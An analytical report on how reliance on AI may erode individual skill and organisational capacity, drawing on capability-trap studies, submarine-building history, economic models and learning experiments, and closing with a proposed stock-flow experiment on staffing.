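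How long rebuilding takes depends on the kind of work. Repenning and Sterman cite research that found delays of a few months for simple processes, such as raising the yield of machines in a workshop, and several years or more for developing new products. They based their theory on more than a dozen case studies, drawn mostly from interviews and company records. The case studies are good evidence that the trap exists, but they can't show how common it is.

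Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, trace erosion to a different decision, how much work managers take on. They studied two software development organisations working in similar conditions, only one of which kept its capability. Managers tried to find the best workload by adjusting it and watching the results, but this led them to overload their staff systematically, an outcome the paper calls the adaptation trap.

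*Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, an earlier paper by Rahmandad that is probably about the same two teams, describes two products at a large technology company. One had led its market until long delays and poor quality set in. Its developers spent 30 to 50 percent of their time on urgent repairs for customers, compared with less than 10 percent on the other product. Developers under pressure skip code reviews and documentation, so they release features faster but make more mistakes. Customers find many of those mistakes only months after the release. In the meantime, managers see the extra output but not the mistakes, and raise the workload again.

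Rahmandad's simulation also has a tipping point. A team that normally handles six new features a month can work off the backlog after demand rises to ten for four months. If demand rises to 13 for the same four months, the team never recovers, even after demand returns to six. It makes so many mistakes under pressure that correcting them keeps the pressure high. This is another case of hysteresis, though the numbers are only illustrative.

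A firm that adopts AI could fall into either trap. If managers raise everyone's targets to match the faster output, the easiest hours to cut are the ones people spend reviewing, documenting and teaching.

### British submarines

Britain lost part of its ability to build nuclear submarines after it finished the Vanguard class in the late 1990s. According to Navy Lookout's *Getting boats to sea*, a lack of orders led many designers and builders to leave, which delayed the next class, the Astute, by almost a decade.

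Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that the Ministry of Defence had awarded the main Astute contract in March 1997. The contract didn't keep the workforce together, perhaps because a new class of submarine needs years of design before a shipyard has much to build. In the staffing example, people left only when they retired, but skilled workers with nothing to do leave much sooner. A gap in orders can therefore deplete the stock of skilled workers faster than a cut in hiring.

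Scott describes the 25 years before 2026 as difficult for the whole industry. Lost knowledge and skills affected every stage from design to commissioning and made the boats later and more expensive. A critic quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK nuclear submarines failing* notes that the sixth Astute boat, HMS Agamemnon, took more than 13 years to build, longer than any other submarine built for the Royal Navy. The article also reports very large cost overruns. Lost skills may not explain all of this, since design problems and funding decisions can also slow a build.

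The government now wants to deliver a boat of the following class, SSN-AUKUS, every 18 months. Lord Case, who chairs the body overseeing the regeneration of Barrow, the shipyard's town, told MPs that this was "a very demanding target". Unless the yard could build each boat within 18 months, meeting the target would mean working on several at once, each with its own trained workers. Britain can build submarines again, but almost three decades after the Astute contract it is still rebuilding its capacity to build them quickly.

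The accounting firm needed about two years to restore a task that a handful of people could relearn from books and old files. Submarine building involves thousands of interdependent tasks, and a team can practise the whole sequence only once every few years. Frequent practice on small problems probably explains much of why the firm recovered faster.

### Knowledge that belongs to nobody in particular

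Organisations rely partly on capacity outside them, in textbooks, professional networks and public forums. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) model what AI could do to this shared stock in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, which MIT summarises on its website.

In the model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. An investor has to understand shares and bonds in general, and also how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both together, which adds to what everyone knows. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and may post the solution online. An hour spent writing it up could save a thousand strangers five minutes each, or about 83 hours in total, though she would gain almost nothing from it.

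AI that gives accurate personal advice removes much of a programmer's reason to investigate a bug herself. She gets a good answer but adds nothing to the shared stock of general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because diseases, markets and software change. As people's general knowledge declines, they gain less from learning about their own case, so they learn even less. Below a critical level, the stock shrinks towards nothing, and personal advice becomes useless because people lack the general understanding to apply it.

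Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI. The risk is lower where people have to keep learning, as in professions with compulsory training, and where forums and search engines spread knowledge well. AI that produced new knowledge would also help, but in the model its contribution has to be very strong to prevent any erosion.

The model implies a drastic policy. A government would first ban this kind of AI until the stock had risen above the critical level, and would then permanently limit how accurate the AI could be. Waiting makes the ban necessary, because a limit alone might not raise a stock that is already too low.

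A permanent limit on accuracy would be very hard to defend to a patient who got worse advice because of it. The evidence for the model is also thin so far. MIT's summary cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as suggestive evidence. A programmer who gets her answer from AI stops posting questions, but many of those questions may have been repeats that added nothing to the stock. A better measure would be the number of problems people solve and publish for the first time.

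### Paying for a human fallback

Firms could also keep their staff in practice in case the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) examines when this is worthwhile. In its two-period model, AI does a task better than the worker but sometimes fails, and the worker then has to do it alone. The firm decides how much to involve her in the work. Involving her more lowers output now but builds or preserves her skill for later.

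A simplified calculation shows why firms may do too little. Suppose AI produces 0.9 units when it works and fails 5 percent of the time. A worker with a skill of 0.6 produces 0.6 units when she has to step in. Average output is then

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885

If her skill drops to 0.3, average output is 0.870, a loss of less than 2 percent. A firm that had to give up 2 percent of its output to keep her in practice would let her skill decline. If the AI failed only 1 percent of the time, the loss would be about 0.3 percent. But whenever the AI failed, the firm would produce half as much as it would have if she had kept her skill. That may be tolerable for an insurer with a backlog of forms, but average output doesn't show the harm from failures that hurt people or that stop every firm using the same AI at once.

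More reliable AI doesn't always reduce the case for keeping workers involved. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn best from a system that mostly works but occasionally fails, so involvement can be highest when reliability is moderate. If workers are free to change employers, involvement can also increase when AI is more capable, meaning that it produces better output when it works, because workers can learn more from it.

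Whether workers can leave also affects whom the firm trains. If they can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and are the weakest fallback. If they can leave and firms pay similar wages, a firm may compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill. Such jobs attract skilled workers most, so the firm may shift its effort towards the best workers who are still below the AI's level. When workers care little about how much skill a job builds, the firm invests less in training than it would if they couldn't leave, because some will take their training to a competitor. One firm may even train workers whom an otherwise identical firm then hires.

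Because beginners are usually the least skilled people in a firm, the result about mobile workers suggests that competition for talent could direct practice away from those who would otherwise become senior staff eight years later. The model covers only two periods and leaves out workers who are better than the AI, so it can't follow a cohort through a whole career. Some employers already require practice. Singh and colleagues cite a report that Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it.

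## Whether AI dependence invites the same error

A manager who sees that her staff have stopped increasing their use of AI may conclude that their unaided skill has stopped falling. She may also expect the skill to return as soon as they use AI less. Both beliefs would repeat the mistake about carbon, because they assume that a stock changes in step with its flows.

The argument about carbon applies to AI only if the harm accumulates, people misjudge it by using the correlation heuristic, and the misjudgment makes them favour delay. Only the first of these conditions has much evidence behind it. There seems to be no published experiment that tests people on a stock-flow question about AI, skill or staffing, so nobody knows whether they would get it wrong.

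### How far the shortcut would mislead

A firm's trained staff is certainly a stock, since it shrinks whenever more people leave than qualify. The evidence on individual skill is less clear. Beginners who have AI do the work for them seem to learn less, but researchers disagree about whether experienced people lose skill they already have.

In the simplest skill equation, skill settles at 1 minus reliance. Someone who expects skill to mirror reliance therefore predicts its final level correctly and is wrong only about the timing. For carbon with fixed removal, the same shortcut also gets the long-run outcome wrong.

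The error in timing can be large or trivial. If reliance grows steadily for T years and then stops, and skill adapts at the rate λ, the share of the eventual loss still to come at that moment is

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Time over which reliance grows | If skill has a half-life of 3.5 years | If skill has a half-life of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 63% | 7% |
| 40 years | 13% | 1% |

If reliance grows over five years and skill has the longer half-life, a manager who tests her staff when reliance levels off might think the worst is over when most of the loss is still to come. In the other three cases, she would be nearly right. Nobody has measured λ for ordinary office work well enough to say which case applies.

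The shortcut would mislead people more about staff. If the firm with 100 senior staff and eight years of training halves its entry hiring in year 0 and keeps it there, the number of senior staff stays level for eight years, then falls over the next 20 years to 50. Anyone who saw in year 7 that both figures were level, and expected senior staff to stay level as long as hiring did, would fail to predict any of the decline.

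People would probably make the same mistake on a written test about AI dependence, since students in experiments misjudge the number of people in a shop or the balance of a current account about as often as they misjudge less familiar stocks. But managers who hire every year may make the mistake less often than those students did.

### What people believe about their own learning

The closest evidence comes from trials that compare how people think AI affected their learning with how it actually did. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and another about a week later.

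Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second, although the evidence for the second gain is statistically marginal. At the end, all the students guessed how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly if their access to AI had been reversed. Those who had worked without AI thought it would have added 25.5 points, more than six times the gain measured on the second test. Those who had been allowed to use it put the gain at 3.0 points.

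So the students with access judged the average effect on themselves quite well, though individual students may have been far off. The same students thought AI had helped others by 11.2 points. Neither group was overconfident about its own score. Both guessed they had answered about 37 or 38 percent of the questions correctly, and the true figure was 51 percent.

In their written comments, the students seem more worried than complacent. Of those who described an effect of AI on learning, 69 percent named both a benefit and a harm, and 43 percent of all coded answers mentioned AI shortcutting the work. The students attend one selective college, so their views can't be taken as the public's. Someone who worries about losing a skill may also still expect to regain it within a week of giving up AI.

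Good assisted work can hide a lack of learning. Students who had AI do the work for them submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI. When they wrote alone a week later, their essays were rated 0.14 standard deviations below that group's. But only about six students used AI only in this way, so the comparison is little more than an illustration.

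Other studies disagree about how well people judge themselves. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between people's ratings of their general knowledge of machine learning and their test scores. People who knew more tended to rate themselves higher, but the correlation could be the same even if everyone overrated themselves. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), a comparison group rated its understanding of a task at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 out of 3 on it. A group that used a technique called future-self explanations rated itself lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36.

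Experience doesn't always correct people's beliefs about AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent. AI slowed them down by 19 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot at a German university that followed people for longer, surveying between 21 and 36 students and staff three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52 to 96 percent, and self-reported confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0 to 72.7 percent. In a group this small, the fall in confidence amounts to about four people. The participants also changed between surveys, and there was no comparison group. If the fall is real, these people were hardly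 complacent, though their skills may not have declined.

People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted a 33 percent rate of AI use, but the actual rate was 47 percent. For five of the tasks, they predicted about 2 percent, but between 21 and 54 percent of people used AI. In the simple skill equation, reliance of 0.33 leads to a skill of 0.67, and reliance of 0.47 leads to a skill of 0.53. A person who reasons correctly about accumulation could therefore still underestimate her loss of skill if she underestimates the flow, which is her use of AI.

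All these studies asked people about the present or recent past. A stock-flow question would be how people expect their skill to change over the next five years if they keep using AI as much as they do now.

### How skill differs from carbon

Mass balance holds for carbon whatever people believe about the climate, because every tonne emitted stays in the air or goes somewhere else. Skill isn't conserved in this way, since a surgeon can teach ten trainees without losing any of her own skill, and all eleven can get rusty in the same year. The inflow and outflow in the skill equation are assumptions about how people learn and forget, and a different assumption, such as faster relearning, gives a different answer. A researcher can mark an answer about carbon wrong by arithmetic alone, but she can mark an answer about skill wrong only if she has also told people how skill changes.

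Skill loss also slows on its own, and people can test for it. Singh and colleagues suggest setting aside some tasks for workers to do without AI. A fall in performance on these tasks after heavy AI use would show how fast skill erodes, and a rise after more hands-on work would show how fast people learn. A firm that ran this test every few months could detect skill loss before the AI failed.

Such tests work best for short, frequent tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80 to 70 percent, a firm would need about 290 unaided tasks before the fall and 290 after it. An insurer can collect that many claims in days, but a shipyard that builds a submarine every few years can't collect a large enough sample.

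People can also change how they use AI without giving it up, which is easier than replacing power stations. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners toward different ways of using the same tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four, the learners who had to do more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. These differences may reflect a smaller loss rather than a gain. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that the guarded tutor in the high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues mitigated the harm, which doesn't mean it improved unaided performance.

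These differences make AI dependence look easier to manage than carbon, but others make it harder. Anyone can look up the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but there is no agreed measure of a profession's unaided skill, and few employers measure it at all. Lambiotte suggests that a population's ability to return to independent work depends on the skill of people who don't use AI and of those who adopted it recently, so a survey would have to sample these groups separately instead of reporting only an average.

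Dependence can also lead to more dependence, because people who lose skill have a reason to hand over more work, as happened at the accounting firm. Carbon in the air doesn't make people burn more coal. A manager who expects reliance to level off may therefore be wrong about the flow as well as the stock. Tools that keep their users engaged would help. In Lambiotte's model, they slow the loss of skill, so AI has to keep its advantage for longer before a population gets locked in, but they don't make it easier to return once everyone has lost their skill.

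### Losing capacity without any mistake

A firm can run down its skills even if everyone involved understands accumulation. Suppose two firms recruit from the same pool of workers. Training a beginner costs 3 and eventually produces skilled work worth 4, but she is as likely to end up at the other firm as to stay. If both firms train a beginner, each expects to gain

2 + 2 − 3 = 1

A firm that stops training while its rival continues still expects 2 from the rival's trainee, at no cost. The rival is left with 2 − 3 = −1. Each firm therefore does better by stopping, whatever the other does, but if both stop, neither gains anything. Teaching the firms how stocks accumulate would not change either decision, but a rule requiring both to train, or a fund that shared the cost, would.

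*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes this kind of pressure in general terms. As AI gets better, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't. Workers and firms will also invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, before it has replaced them. Capacity could then fall while reliance is still low. The skill equation predicts the reverse, so this would surprise anyone who used reliance as a warning sign.

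The harm may also fall on people who had no say. A manager can take the early gains and leave before the loss matters, as in the augmentation trap, and a client may get worse advice years later. Some delay is also reasonable when people expect to learn something useful and can still repair the damage. Support for waiting in a survey would therefore be weak evidence that people misunderstand stocks.

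### The dispute over gradual harm

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to voters. People might get richer meanwhile, and the growth could hide how little say they still had.

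They expect that people could notice the loss and still fail to stop it. A state that tried to protect jobs would have to resist companies using their new wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Their argument doesn't depend on people misunderstanding accumulation, but it does depend on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role, and on the pressures being stronger than any attempt to coordinate against them.

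Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, puts more weight on damage that builds up unseen. She contrasts a sudden takeover by an extremely capable AI with a series of smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. Together these harms weaken a society's resilience, until an event it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. In this report's terms, resilience is the stock and the harms drain it. But she leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so a government can't use her theory to judge how close it is.

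Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with much of this. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity in factories until nearly 40 years after the first central power station. A study from August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

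In reply to Kasirzadeh, they agree that lost jobs, eroded trust and concentrated power could be extremely serious, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They attribute these harms mainly to people and companies using AI to pursue their own interests.

If they are right about the pace, skill will be easier to monitor. The table above shows that if reliance grew over 40 years, only about an eighth of the loss would still be to come when reliance levelled off, even with the longer half-life, so people would see most of the harm as it happened. But the figure for working hours is two years old, and ChatGPT alone now has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Contractor and Reyes. Adoption can also be very fast in one profession, such as programming, even when it is slow across the economy.

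Instead of restricting AI, Narayanan and Kapoor propose building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They want governments to fund this in advance, through early-warning systems, incident reports and stronger public institutions, so it is not a wait-and-see policy. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They also argue that harm arises when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, so people can intervene at many points.

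The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* acknowledges that resilience requires many agencies and firms to work together, and that the US government has a poor record of doing so. The essay is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders does not help a hospital that has stopped training its doctors to work without AI.

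Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios from a sociologist's point of view. In his reading, Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the harm worse, and they describe societies that move toward disaster with almost no resistance. He expects strikes, political movements and personal resistance to slow, redirect or reverse the process. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of AI could cause major upheaval before the technology does.

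This is a fair criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, mainly to explain why it might fail. Resistance also depends on people seeing something to resist. Workers who lose their jobs know it at once and may organise, but accountants who gradually forget how to do a task while the software gets every answer right see nothing to protest about.

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about whether people will still be able to adapt when they need to. A hospital can retrain its doctors if some experienced teachers remain, there or elsewhere. If every hospital has let the same skill lapse, adapting gets harder the longer people wait, and Kasirzadeh's account of shrinking resilience fits better than Narayanan and Kapoor's. But the loss is local, and retraining can remedy it, if universities, regulators and some of the hospitals keep the skill alive.

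### A test with trainees and retirements

To test whether people misjudge dependence, researchers could rewrite the carbon task with staff in place of carbon dioxide. Staff numbers suit the task better than skill because staff can be counted and the right answer follows from arithmetic.

Participants would read about a profession with 10,000 trained members. Each year 500 retire and only 250 join, because AI has taken over much of the work that beginners used to do. A graph would show the profession shrinking to 8,750 members over ten years and then staying at that size, with retirements remaining at 500 a year. Participants would choose the path that the yearly number of new members must follow to match the graph.

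The number of new members has to double, to 500 a year. If it rose in a straight line over the ten years, the profession would lose the 1,250 members shown in the graph. Someone who copied the shape of the graph would instead have the number of new members fall by an eighth, to about 219 a year, and then level off. The profession would then go on losing about 281 members a year.

The task would have to state that the profession needs 8,750 trained people however good AI gets. Otherwise, participants who expect AI to replace senior staff could give a wrong answer without misunderstanding anything, just as some students in the first carbon task may have expected plants to absorb far more carbon. Participants should also answer both in words and on a graph, since the format affects how many people succeed.

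A matched group would get the same numbers in a problem about carbon. On an imaginary planet, people emit 500 units a year, natural processes remove 250, and the amount in the air rises from 10,000 units to 11,250 and stays there. To keep it there, emissions have to fall to 250, the same as removals. Because the stock falls in the staffing problem but rises in the carbon problem, another group should get the staffing numbers in a problem about water draining from a tank, to check whether falling stocks are harder to reason about in general.

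The researchers would then ask about policy. The staffing group would advise one large employer, which could pay for extra training places now, once shortages disrupt its work, or never. The carbon group would advise one country on cutting emissions, with the same choices. Acting now and acting later would cost the same per year, so that participants choose based on timing rather than price. For this question, the researchers would drop the assumption about how many people the profession needs and ask participants how likely they think it is that AI will fill the gap, since someone who thinks that very likely may have a good reason to wait.

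Two more features would separate the possible causes of delay. Before the task, a random half of each group would get a short lesson on accumulation, and the rest would get an equally long and worrying lesson that left accumulation out. A second random half, chosen independently of the first, would read that all competing employers, or all other countries, had to take the same action at the same time.

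| Hypothesis | Answers without the accumulation lesson | Effect of that lesson | Effect of binding rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misjudge staffing, and this makes them wait | About as many copied curves as with carbon | Fewer errors and less support for waiting | Little or none |
| People misjudge staffing but choose policies for other reasons | About as many copied curves as with carbon | Fewer errors, but no change in support for waiting | Depends on the reasons |
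| People understand staffing better than carbon | Far fewer copied curves | Little, since there is little to correct | Depends on the reasons |
| Competition makes people wait | Could go either way | No change in support for waiting | Less support for waiting |

Varying the topic, lesson and rivals gives eight combinations. With 195 people in each, the study would need 1,560 people in total. Every main comparison would then have about 390 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. The group with the water tank would need another 390 people.

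The researchers should recruit people who make hiring decisions as well as students. A student loses nothing by advising an imaginary employer to wait, while a manager may know from experience how long it takes to replace someone who retires. The researchers should also repeat the policy question some months later, because a lesson that changes people's minds only briefly won't affect next year's hiring.
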